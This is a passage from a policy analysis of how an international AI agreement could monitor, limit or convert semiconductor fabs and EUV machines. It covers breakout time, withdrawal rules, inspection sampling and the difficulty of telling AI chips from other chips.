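| Working dies a year | 1.06 million | 2.27 million | 3.12 million |
| Days to supply 100,000 processors | 69 | 32 | 23 |

The last row assumes two dies per processor, as in Nvidia's B200. On that assumption, a data centre with 100,000 processors would need three to ten weeks of one machine's output.

These figures are upper bounds for the stated yield and number of layers, because they assume nothing else limits production. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 lithography layers, so the fab also needs DUV machines for the 50 or so that don't use EUV, along with enough etching, deposition and packaging equipment to keep up. The processors also need HBM, and making memory uses EUV machines too. Servers also contain central processors and networking chips, some made on the same 3 nm lines.

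Patel's ratio of three and a half machines to a gigawatt includes these other chips, so it gives a more realistic answer. If each processor uses about 2 kilowatts with its share of cooling and networking, 100,000 of them need 200 megawatts. One machine would take a little over eight months to make the chips for that. Even at this slower rate, if a declaration listed 299 machines out of 300, the missing one could make enough chips to fill a large data centre every year, provided it was in a working fab.

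### Chips that already exist

Controls on chipmaking equipment do not affect the chips already in data centres. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would need two years to perform that many. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of them would need less than three hours. Patel says that OpenAI alone had about two gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which would be around a million processors at 2 kilowatts each.

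If dangerous AI is close, new chips may hardly matter. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that when AI advances fast, the location of the important chips is already settled, and that decisions about fabs matter over the next decade but not before 2028. *AI Breakout Time* forecasts that, at current rates, AI able to improve itself without human help is one to two years away, which is less time than it takes to build a fab. On that forecast, a country that lost all its chipmaking machines could still develop such AI with the chips already in its data centres.

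The case for controlling machines is much stronger if progress takes longer. At the growth rate Gan assumes, the chips in use today would make up only a sixteenth of the world's computing power in two years. Stopping production now would prevent that growth, while waiting a year would leave four times as much computing power to monitor.

Better algorithms are a problem however long rebuilding takes, because they reduce the number of chips a country needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a job that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 400 after five years and about two after ten. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

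That rate comes from years in which companies were free to publish and had a growing supply of chips to experiment with. An agreement that limited both would probably lower it, but nobody knows by how much. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms and on chip design and manufacturing for this reason. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, requires its verification plans to work even under pessimistic assumptions, including fast algorithmic progress. *AI Breakout Time* proposes tightening the limits whenever a better method leaks, if necessary by destroying some of the most capable models.

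The longest estimate of breakout time comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who say that if countries decommissioned existing chips and the whole supply chain, it "might take a decade or more" for one of them to rebuild. They do not show how they reached this figure. It is plausible for a country that had to invent its own EUV machine, given that ASML took 17 years. A group of countries that still had ASML's engineers and drawings could surely do it faster. And if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, after several years a country might need so few chips that a small fab with older technology could make enough.

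The MIRI authors do not recommend shutting off every AI chip, although they think superintelligence could kill everyone. They believe that inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them, and that with strong verification and the will to enforce the rules, governments could stop a violator even while AI chips exist. They also want people to keep the benefits of current AI, and they doubt that a longer breakout time would justify losing them. Their confidence is a little surprising, because they also say that research on AI verification is at an early stage and expect that inspectors would at first need continuous access to data centres. As a fallback, if inspectors could not track a factory's output, the draft would require the factory to stop making AI chips until they could.

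### A limit on yearly production

The parties could set a yearly production quota, rather than banning production or leaving it unlimited. The MIRI draft would let its governing council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The quota would be large enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth for approved uses, but too small for a country to build up a stockpile before leaving the agreement.

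Suppose the world had 10 million AI processors, each lasting five years. Replacing them would take 2 million a year, and growth of 5 percent would add another 500,000. The council would then have to divide the 2.5 million among countries and companies, but the draft does not explain how. Stating the quota in total processing power would also be safer, because a fab could otherwise meet a limit on the number of chips by making each one faster. Removal of old chips from the count would have to be verifiable too, and under the draft a broken or retired chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

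A quota would have limited effect on breakout time if the machines stayed in place. At 2 kilowatts each, 2.5 million processors would draw five gigawatts, and by Patel's ratio about 18 EUV machines could make that many in a year. The world has more than ten times as many machines. Most of the others would be making chips for phones and computers, but their owners could switch to AI chips. If 280 machines did so, they could expose the wafers for a full year's quota in a little over three weeks, although memory and packaging would delay the finished processors. To lengthen breakout time, parties would therefore have to limit the number of machines capable of making AI chips or keep the spare ones in custody.

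Ordinary computers could also become a way around the quota. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a response if production of consumer hardware heads towards twice its current level. Governments could then issue a fixed number of tradable production permits, redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or do both, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. At today's level, the risk is small according to the article, because a secret project would need something like 5 to 10 percent of all the computers in the world, and a government could hardly collect those without anyone noticing.

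### Leaving the agreement lawfully

A country may be able to break out lawfully by withdrawing from the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, summarizes the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state can withdraw if the treaty allows it or if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal provision, a state can't leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks such a change might occur if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the agreement's members.

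Many arms-control treaties include an exit clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member leave on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The MIRI draft uses almost the same words but requires 12 months' notice, which protects members against each other. Finke recommends four months, to protect members against countries outside the agreement. If such a country acquired enough chips and began building a data centre, members would need to be free of their limits before it finished, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

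The MIRI draft would also require a departing country, during the 12 months, to send its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to places approved by the council, or make them permanently inoperable. MIRI says it knows of no earlier treaty that goes so far. A government that was leaving in order to build AI would seem to have little reason to comply, but the draft would let other parties act against the country, with military action as a last resort, if there were credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

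The parties could prepare for a withdrawal by keeping important equipment in third countries from the start. Scher and colleagues mention this as an option for AI infrastructure, along with switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, but they leave both out of the draft.

Where the lithography machines are kept would matter a lot if a country refused to hand anything over. A country with a monitored fab on its own territory could build a data centre during the notice period, start making AI chips without limits on the day it left the agreement, and have the first wafers about three months later. That would be 15 months after it gave notice under the MIRI draft and seven months under Finke's proposal, both less than the two to three years that *AI Breakout Time* recommends. If its lithography machines were abroad, it would first have to get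 them back or build new ones.

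## Monitoring machines that stay in use

Monitored use lets a fab keep making chips while inspectors track its machines and its output. It costs the chip industry less than any other disposition, and makers of phones and cars keep their suppliers. But it leaves a country only about three months away from new AI chips, so inspectors would have to notice a violation within weeks. They would need to know that the declared machines are still in place, that the fab has no others, and that it makes only what its owner reports.

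### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers chip production. Under paragraph 1, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of every facility that makes or could make AI chips, along with key inputs to production. Monitoring would follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging, assembly and sale to installation in a declared data centre. The paragraph explicitly includes HBM production, so memory fabs would be monitored even if they made no processors. It leaves the monitoring methods and the exact definition of a production facility to annexes that have not yet been written.

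Paragraph 2 of the draft halts AI chip production at any facility where tracking is not feasible or has not begun, until the technical body accepts the monitoring there. This gives fab owners a reason to cooperate, because every week of delay costs them money. But the draft lets each member of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, veto the technical body's decisions. Either government could keep the other's fabs from making AI chips by vetoing acceptance of the monitoring.

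When a fab closes or switches to other products, paragraph 3 has the technical body oversee the change, after which monitoring ends.

The strictest rules are in paragraph 4, on sales and transfers. Sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, but each sale of the equipment that makes them needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the buyer's country might divert the machine or leave the agreement. The council would presume denial of sales of both chips and equipment to countries outside the agreement.

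The equipment rule covers sales within a country as well as between countries. Lam Research could not sell Intel an etching machine for a fab in Oregon unless China agreed. The council would also have to make a very large number of decisions. ASML alone sold 131 immersion machines in 2025, and the draft's definition of equipment also covers machines for deposition, etching, inspection, testing and packaging. The council could, and in practice would have to, delegate routine approvals to the technical body.

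Scher and colleagues are strict about equipment because they reasonably worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. But if two rivals must agree on every sale, machines will tend to stay where they are now, which favours the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. China has no confirmed EUV machines and would probably want something in return for accepting this.

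Paragraphs 5 and 6 cover other advanced chips (those made at 28 nm or better) and the equipment for making them. Members could trade these freely with each other but would need authorisation to sell them to non-members. The draft defines AI chipmaking equipment by its use, so an immersion machine bought for 28 nm car chips would not need the council's approval, even if its owner later switched it to AI processors. Monitoring under paragraph 1 might reveal the switch, but only if the annex counted that fab as a potential producer of AI chips. Paragraph 7 contains the production quota discussed earlier.

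Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring HBM production, processor fabrication, the later manufacturing steps and EUV machines. They consider this feasible because most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which they think only two or three plants can run. Newer AI chips also come from 3 nm lines, so inspectors would now have somewhat more plants to cover. If monitoring failed, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips, but inspectors would still have to visit plants to check that they weren't making any.

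### Checks inside a declared fab

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers the detail that Article VI leaves to its annexes. It describes how inspectors could verify a country's declared AI chips, mostly with methods that nuclear inspectors already use. Baker presents the system to show that reliable verification is possible and does not recommend it as policy. Each country would report the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of its chipmaking machines as well as its chips.

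An owner might declare all its machines but under-report what they make. To detect this, Baker proposes putting instruments on the machines or their power supplies, checking the fab's purchases of materials, and monitoring its gates for undeclared shipments.

Suppose a fab uses one EUV machine to make only AI processors with 20 EUV layers. A sealed counter on the machine records 591,000 exposures in a year, the figure calculated earlier from Patel's working speed. The owner reports 25,000 finished wafers, which would need 500,000 exposures. The remaining 91,000 exposures would be enough for about 4,500 more wafers, or roughly 80,000 processors.

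The owner could point out that engineers repeat exposures that go wrong and run test wafers to keep the machine calibrated. It could also claim that its process has 23 or 24 EUV layers, which would account for nearly the whole gap. A counter is therefore of limited use unless inspectors know the number of layers, which chipmakers would rather not disclose.

Purchase records would help, because the fab had to buy the hidden wafers as blanks. If the fab bought 30,000 and shipped 25,000, inspectors could ask to see the 5,000 it said it had scrapped. The fab would have to keep its scrap until inspectors had counted it, and inspectors would have to check that the broken wafers were not mostly old test wafers.

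An owner might instead install a machine that it never declared. To catch this, Baker proposes inspections specifically for undeclared machines and checks of the building's layout. Nuclear inspectors call such layout checks design information verification. They compare a building with the plans its owner has submitted, looking for secret rooms and unreported construction. An EUV machine is hard to hide because it needs a large cleanroom, a floor almost free of vibration, and supplies of power and cooling water that inspectors can trace. Baker would also check suppliers' sales and monitor the gates for incoming machine parts.

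Quick access matters less for inspecting machines than for inspecting wafers. In countries that have accepted the IAEA's stronger inspection rules, inspectors can gain access within two hours in some circumstances, according to Baker. Workers could not take apart a 200-ton machine in that time, but they could easily move a cart of wafers to another room. Still, a wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, so inspectors who visited monthly would have about three chances to find a secret batch.

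Baker tentatively judges the whole system highly reliable and estimates that some of its layers would each detect a violation at least 90 percent of the time, though these are judgements rather than test results. The best evidence for them is that he found no case of a country diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The agency's serious failures were at sites that countries had never declared. This record is encouraging for declared fabs, but chips are harder to account for than uranium. Uranium does not disappear, so inspectors can weigh what enters and leaves a facility, whereas a fab discards a varying share of its product and only the owner knows how large that share should be.

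### Identifying a machine whose parts change

To check a list of machines, inspectors must be able to identify each one. A serial number on a metal plate is not enough, because someone could unscrew the plate and attach it to another machine. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly consider basic serial numbers on chips too easy to defeat.

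EUV machines also change over their lives. ASML's engineers replace worn parts, such as the mirror that collects light from the tin plasma, and sometimes upgrade whole modules. Ten years after a machine is declared, much of it may have been replaced.

The parties could tie a machine's identity to the parts that are hardest to replace. The best candidates are the main frame, which normally stays in place, and the projection optics, which only Zeiss makes. Inspectors could attach to each a tag that nobody can copy or remove intact, such as clear resin with randomly scattered reflective flakes, and photograph the pattern of flakes. The IAEA already uses tamper-evident seals with unique identifiers, as Wasil and colleagues describe.

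Inspectors could also check a machine's optics. Each set has its own pattern of tiny errors, which engineers measure when they calibrate the machine. An inspector could compare a new measurement with an old one. However, the pattern drifts, and ASML and its customers might not want to disclose it.

Without a rule for replaced parts, an owner could use them to build an undeclared machine. Suppose a fab with 20 machines orders a light source for one, a wafer stage for another and new optics for a third, then keeps and repairs the old parts. After several years, it might have most of a twenty-first machine. To prevent that, the supplier would report each new module, inspectors would tag it on arrival, and the owner would return the old one or destroy it while inspectors watched. The number of sets of optics in a country should then equal its declared machines plus its declared spares. This method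 depends on suppliers' records, so it would work much better for ASML's machines than for those that a Chinese company builds and services itself.

### How many machines to count

Inspectors could check every machine on the list or only a random sample. The right choice depends on how many missing machines would matter.

Assume that an agreement covers 300 EUV machines and that owners have secretly removed 10. Inspectors choose machines at random from the list and go to see whether each is where it should be. The chance that the first machine they choose is present is 290/300. If it is, the chance for the next one is 289/299, and so on. The chance of finding nothing wrong is therefore

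290/300 × 289/299 × 288/298 × …

with one fraction for each machine checked. After 61 machines the product is 0.099, so inspectors have a 90 percent chance of having found at least one gap. The required sample grows quickly as the number of missing machines falls:

| Missing machines out of 300 | Machines to check for a 90% chance of finding at least one gap | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 20% |
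| 5 | 110 | 37% |
| 2 | 205 | 68% |
| 1 | 270 | 90% |

To have a 90 percent chance of finding a single missing machine, inspectors would have to check 270 of the 300, so they might as well check them all. A single machine matters because, in a working fab, it could make the dies for 100,000 AI processors in about ten weeks, or in a little over eight months if it also had to make their memory and the data centre's other chips. If inspectors checked a new random sample of 61 every three months, they would have only a one-in-five chance each time of noticing that it was gone. They would need 11 rounds, or nearly three years, for a 90 percent chance of noticing.

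A full count would take relatively few inspections. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Even if memory fabs brought the total to 30, visiting each one monthly would mean 360 visits a year. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker.

Sampling makes more sense for deposition and etching machines, which are far more numerous. If an agreement covered 30,000 of them and owners had hidden 300, about 230 random checks would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one gap. One missing etching machine would not matter much, because a secret fab would need many other machines. Baker points out that random sampling works well when a violation involves many items, as it would with AI chips but not with EUV machines.

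### Portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna

The best-known example of portal monitoring comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The treaty allowed such inspections for thirteen years.

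Inspectors at Votkinsk faced a problem similar to one that fab inspectors would face. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked much alike from outside, so inspectors could not tell them apart just by watching trucks leave. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it. They could not enter the trucks or the plants, so they could not see the assembly halls, what engineers were designing, or how many missiles were waiting inside.

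The treaty eliminated more than 2,600 missiles. Russia later developed a banned missile, and Baker reports that the United States accused it of a violation about five years after development began. He still counts this as a success for verification, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. The case provides little evidence about portal monitoring, because the inspectors left in 2001, before the violation began. It does suggest that an agreement on chipmaking machines should continue inspections for as long as the machines work.

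Portal monitoring suits missiles because they are large, but a standard box of 25 wafers fits in the boot of a car. At 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 60 percent, one box contains 900 working dies, enough for 450 processors with two dies each. A data centre with 100,000 processors would need about 220 boxes, or a few van loads. A rule that exempted small vehicles would therefore let wafers through unchecked, so inspectors at a fab would need to check cars and perhaps bags.

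Anyone who smuggled out wafers would still have to cut them up, obtain HBM and package the parts together to make AI chips. Inspectors could watch the gates of the memory and packaging plants too, so Scher and colleagues have good reason to propose monitoring the whole chain and not just the fab.

### What fab owners would object to

Fab owners would worry most about their trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that fab inspections are invasive and threaten intellectual property, and inspectors may need highly specialised knowledge to spot a violation. These problems make each other worse, because an engineer who can recognise a disguised production line can probably also learn how to copy it. An expert walking through one of TSMC's fabs would learn which machines the company uses for which steps and how many of each it needs, which would be very useful to a competitor such as SMIC.

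Managed access is the usual way to protect confidential information during inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows it in challenge inspections, where the inspected country may cover equipment, turn off screens and limit which rooms inspectors enter. In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. In a fab, the owner could cover the control screens and product labels but leave the machines' identification tags visible, while inspectors chose which rooms to visit. Inspectors could then count the machines but not check how many layers a chip has, so the owner would have to disclose more to prove what the fab produces than to prove what machines it has.

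The choice of inspectors could also help. A country can refuse particular IAEA inspectors, and an AI agreement could let Taiwan or the United States insist on inspectors from countries with no competing chip industry. But most people who know how to run an advanced fab have worked for one of a few companies in a few countries, so neutral experts would be scarce. The agreement would probably also need to restrict where inspectors could work afterward.

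Contamination is easier to manage. A speck of dust can ruin a die, and people shed particles even in cleanroom suits, so advanced fabs keep as few people as possible on the production floor and move wafers in sealed boxes on overhead tracks. But ASML's technicians enter these rooms regularly, and trained inspectors could wear the same suits and follow the same rules. Owners would have more reason to object to the inspectors' instruments, which might need cleaning and testing before they went near a machine.

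Inspections could also interrupt production. If inspectors had to open a machine's housing, the owner would have to stop it, and each lost day would reduce output by about 80 wafers at Patel's figure for the machine's working speed. But at Patel's figure of 90 percent uptime, an EUV machine is already idle for about 36 days a year. Inspectors could check internal seals during maintenance and read external tags while the machine was running. For comparison, Baker's calculation of inspection costs assumes that a nuclear power plant loses two days of production a year to safeguards, which most countries accept.

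Automated logs could reduce the number of inspection visits. Chipmaking machines already record each wafer they process, because the owner needs the data to find faults. A sealed recorder could pass on only the machine's identity and its daily total of exposures, and keep the number of layers, the light settings and the yield inside the fab. But the owner controls the machine's software and could falsify the data before it reached the recorder. Inspectors would want a separate measurement, such as the machine's power use, though this would show only that the machine ran, not what it printed. Rival governments would also have to agree on who built the recorder.

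Monitoring would need equipment on a scale the IAEA already manages. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide. Two cameras for each of 300 EUV machines would total 600. The agency also publishes advice on designing nuclear facilities so that they are easier to inspect, and similar advice could help companies planning new fabs decide where to put cameras and sealed cable routes.

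Private industry also has permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention that the US nuclear regulator places two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is on site. But those inspectors work for the company's own government, while TSMC would be admitting inspectors who report to a foreign government, possibly the one it fears most.

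### Taiwan

Any agreement that monitors AI chip production needs access to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan could not easily sign such a treaty, because China claims the island as its territory and few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Under the proposal, Taiwan would make a similar declaration about AI and accept both routine and challenge inspections.

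The precedent is useful but weaker than they suggest. The government in Taipei signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations, so they are wrong to write that Taiwan follows the treaty without having signed it. The three-way agreement dates from 1971, the year Taipei lost that seat. The inspections therefore continued a commitment Taiwan had already made, whereas an AI agreement would have to create a new one, with Beijing taking part in the negotiations.

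In 1988 the United States also pressured Taiwan into shutting down a secret nuclear weapons programme, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist had passed information about it to the CIA. The United States might have similar influence over Taiwan's chip industry, but it would be using that influence to support an agreement with China.

Article VI would make it hard for TSMC to buy equipment however the parties treated Taiwan. If Taiwan counted as an outsider, the council would presume denial of any sale of AI chipmaking equipment to TSMC. If it counted as a member, each sale would still need the council's consensus, so China could veto it. Beijing could block the replacement of an ageing EUV machine without giving a public reason. A three-way agreement would avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state but would not remove the veto. The parties could fix this by approving like-for-like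 replacements in advance and allowing new equipment only after inspectors confirmed that the old equipment had been removed.

### How feasible the studies think this is

Published studies rate fab inspections favourably as a verification method, but they assess different things. Harack and colleagues, for example, summarise how verifiable whole agreements would be, while Scher and Thiergart rate individual methods.

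| Study | What it rates | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs | High feasibility, less than one year |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Tracking raw materials and component parts | Medium feasibility, one to three years |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Inspecting fabs | Expertise exists, but the parties must decide what standards to require |
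| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Regulating computation in data centres | Not verifiable today, verifiable after five years of serious effort |

Scher and Thiergart use "high" to mean that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" to mean that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They have low confidence in most of the ratings. Their time estimates include putting a method into practice. But they assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they call very optimistic, so "less than one year" is an estimate of how fast determined governments could act. The lower rating for materials and parts matters for Baker's system, which relies on purchase records to detect hidden output and hidden machines. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips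 to be worth tracking.

Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that governments will use AI for secret work and that small data centres will be able to train large models together. Their lower rating is consistent with the higher one for fabs, because counting machines and tracking chips as they leave a factory are easier than proving what a chip has computed.

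The favourable ratings are also not fully independent. Aaron Scher worked on the MIRI draft and on both of the studies just compared, and Peter Barnett worked on the draft and on the study by Wasil and colleagues. None of these works reports a trial in a working fab. A chipmaker and a friendly government could run one without a treaty. They could tag the machines in one fab, install a few recorders, and have a second team try to hide wafers from the inspectors.

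If the ratings are right, inspectors could be in the fabs several years before anyone could reliably verify how data centres were using AI chips. During those years, new chips would go to declared sites where inspectors could count them but might not be able to tell how they were used. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, so a fully supervised fab could be making AI chips that data centres had to keep switched off.

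## Converting factories to other chips

Conversion would let a fab stay open but stop it from making AI chips. The owner would keep its building, its staff and often its machines, so governments and companies would find conversion easier to accept than custody or destruction. But the owner may be able to convert the fab back.

Converting a factory to other chips can mean three different measures. In a product change, the fab uses the same machines to make phone or car chips instead. In a machine change, engineers remove or replace equipment so that the line can no longer make AI chips. In a step removal, the processor fabs keep operating, but the parties close one stage that AI chips depend on, such as stacking HBM or mounting it beside the processor.

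### How each conversion works and how long it lasts

Changing the product is the cheapest way to convert a fab. A fab prints each chip design from a set of masks, so switching from AI processors to phone processors at the same node mainly requires new masks and new customers. Inspectors would check which masks the fab keeps, what is on the wafers and what the fab ships. The owner could have new AI wafers about three months after switching back. Destroying the old masks would add weeks or a few months, because a mask maker can produce another set from the design files, and nobody can prove that a company has deleted those files. A product change therefore gives hardly any more breakout time than monitored use.

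Changes to the machines can last much longer. The owner might remove the EUV machines from a 3 nm line and use the rest to make 28 nm chips, or ASML might take the projection optics out of each machine and leave the frame. Changing only the software would achieve little, since the owner could reverse it in an afternoon. Inspectors would check the seals where modules were removed and watch for deliveries of replacements.

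How long it takes to reverse a change to a machine depends on what happened to the parts that were removed. If the optics are stored nearby, engineers could refit and align them within months. If the optics were destroyed in front of inspectors, the owner would have to order replacements from Zeiss and wait a year or more, assuming the agreement allowed the sale.

Step removal needs the fewest inspectors, because three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and TSMC does much of the advanced packaging. Inspectors would check that the machines that bond memory chips into stacks are gone, and that new memory wafers lack the vertical connections that stacking requires. They would also check that packaging plants don't ship processors with HBM in the same package.

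However, a country could rebuild a packaging line much faster than a lithography line, perhaps within a year. IAPS's judgement of Chinese toolmakers suggests that China could supply the simpler machines itself. A fab could also keep making large processor dies and store them to package later. To prevent that, the agreement would have to limit stocks of unpackaged dies and HBM as well as finished chips.

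### Telling AI chips from other chips

Inspectors can verify that a factory has switched to other chips only if they can recognise an AI chip. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips and phone chips are "easily differentiated". They name two signs of a current AI chip: a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and specialised units for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in training or running a model. But they write that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Both statements are fair, because graphics chips are harder than phone chips to distinguish from AI chips.

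The table gives approximate figures for recent products.

| | Phone processor | Server processor | Gaming graphics chip | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest die | About 100 mm² | 70–600 mm² | Up to 750 mm² | About 800 mm², often two per package |
| Matrix units | One small block | Few or none | Hundreds | Hundreds |
| Memory | 8–16 GB, on or beside the processor | Separate plug-in modules | Up to 32 GB, soldered around the package | 80 GB or more of HBM inside the package |
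| Base under the dies | Ordinary | Usually ordinary | Ordinary | Very fine wiring between processor and HBM |

Inspectors could see the size of the dies first. Once the fab has printed a few layers, a wafer shows a grid of either about 60 large dies or more than 600 dies of the size used in phones. Under a microscope, matrix units look like blocks of circuitry repeated hundreds of times, although later layers of wiring cover them. Inspectors could also recognise the connections for HBM, because one stack needs at least 1,024 data lines, while a channel of ordinary server memory needs 64. At the packaging plant, the HBM stacks are visible beside the processor, and at final testing inspectors could measure how fast the chip multiplies matrices.

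Inspectors could see a chip's design in the masks before production began, but the masks also contain the trade secrets of every company that orders phone or car chips from the fab. A blurred image that showed the size of each block of the chip, but not the circuits inside it, might be enough for inspectors.

Inspectors could check a random sample of wafers. If a converted fab made 30,000 wafers a month and hid AI dies on 1 percent of them, those 300 wafers would supply about 5,400 two-die processors a month, or 65,000 a year, using the die count and yield assumed earlier. By the same sampling arithmetic as for etching machines, about 230 random checks would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the hidden wafers that month. This assumes that inspectors would recognise the dies and that the owner could not move the wafers out of sight first.

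A designer could make recognition much harder:

- Splitting the processor into smaller dies would defeat a check on size. AMD's MI300X, an AI chip that competes with Nvidia's, has eight computing dies of about 115 mm² each, close to the size of a phone processor. An inspector could see what they were for only from the layout or at the packaging plant.
- Some AI chips use no HBM. Groq's first chips, which run models but are not meant for training them, keep all their data in memory on the processor itself, and running one large model takes hundreds of them. Cerebras trains models on processors the size of a whole wafer, also without HBM.
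- The same die can go into different products. Nvidia uses one design in both the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40S, a data-centre card for AI. Nobody inspecting the wafer could say which product a die would end up in.
- A company could sell a capable chip with its matrix units locked by software and unlock them later. Software locks have failed before. In 2021 Nvidia limited how well one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit.

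For these reasons, limits on a finished chip's performance would be more reliable than a description of its appearance. But companies design products to fit just under such limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. The government dropped the condition on link speed a year later. An agreement would need a quick way to revise its limits, but under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could veto a revision.

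### A ban on all new AI chips

A ban on all new AI chips, Scher and colleagues' fallback if monitoring fails, would require every fab in the world to make only other kinds of chips. It would simplify part of the inspectors' work, because any AI chip leaving a factory would be a violation. They would not have to follow each chip to a declared data centre or compare production with a quota.

The definition of an AI chip would matter much more under a ban than when inspectors only track AI chips, because the maker of a borderline product would lose the product rather than just have some extra paperwork. The MIRI draft's definition includes hardware not designed for AI that users can effectively repurpose for it. A strict reading would cover powerful gaming cards.

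Scher and colleagues avoid this problem for data centres by counting total processing power. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s needs monitoring, whatever the makers call the chips. By the measure in the draft, an RTX 4090 has about a third of the processing power of an H100, so 48 of them would reach the limit. This works because inspectors can see how many chips are connected in a data centre. A fab's owner does not know who will connect its chips later, so a production ban needs a limit for each chip.

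If Anyone Builds It argues that stopping production of specialised AI chips need not affect consumer hardware much, and that inspectors could check that fabs make only other kinds of chip. The claim about consumer hardware is plausible for phones and most laptops, but less so for high-end gaming cards. Scientists who simulate physics or the weather also sometimes use AI chips, as the advocates acknowledge. Data centres running permitted AI services would be unable to replace failed chips.

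A ban, like a quota, would do little to lengthen breakout time if the machines stayed unchanged, because a government that left the agreement could order its fabs to resume making AI chips the same day.

### When inspectors could leave

Under paragraph 3 of Article VI in the MIRI draft, monitoring ends once a fab's repurposing is satisfactory. But if the machines have not been modified, the owner could return them to making AI chips. If an owner moved 18 EUV machines to phone chips and the inspectors then left, the factory could later produce the whole hypothetical quota of 2.5 million AI processors a year without being monitored.

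The draft has stricter rules for broken chips than for working factories. Broken chips must be accounted for until inspectors certify their destruction, and their owners need permission even to salvage parts. This makes little sense, because a working factory could make millions of new chips.

Scher and colleagues could reply that paragraph 1 covers every facility "potentially producing" AI chips, so a fab with working EUV machines would never qualify for release because it could always make AI chips again. In that case, a product change would never be satisfactory, and paragraph 3 would apply only to fabs that had lost important machines. If this is the intended meaning, the draft should state it, because it currently leaves the meaning of "satisfactorily" to the technical body.

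The Chemical Weapons Convention has much more detailed rules for plants that once made chemical weapons. They appear in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, part of the annex that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) applies. A country that wanted to convert a plant had to ask permission, justify the request, list the equipment it would keep and explain how it would avoid leaving a standby capability to make weapons. Inspectors then visited, and the conference of all members decided. If any member objected, interested members could consult for up to 90 days. Work could not start until the country had accepted an inspection plan.

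The convention also distinguishes specialised equipment from standard equipment. Specialised equipment includes the reactors and other machinery that made the chemical agent, along with anything built specially for a weapons plant. The owner had to destroy all of it before the plant could count as converted, but could keep standard equipment, which ordinary chemical companies also use. The convention classifies buildings similarly. Under the definitions reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a building is specialised if it contains specialised equipment set up for production, or has features that ordinary chemical plants lack.

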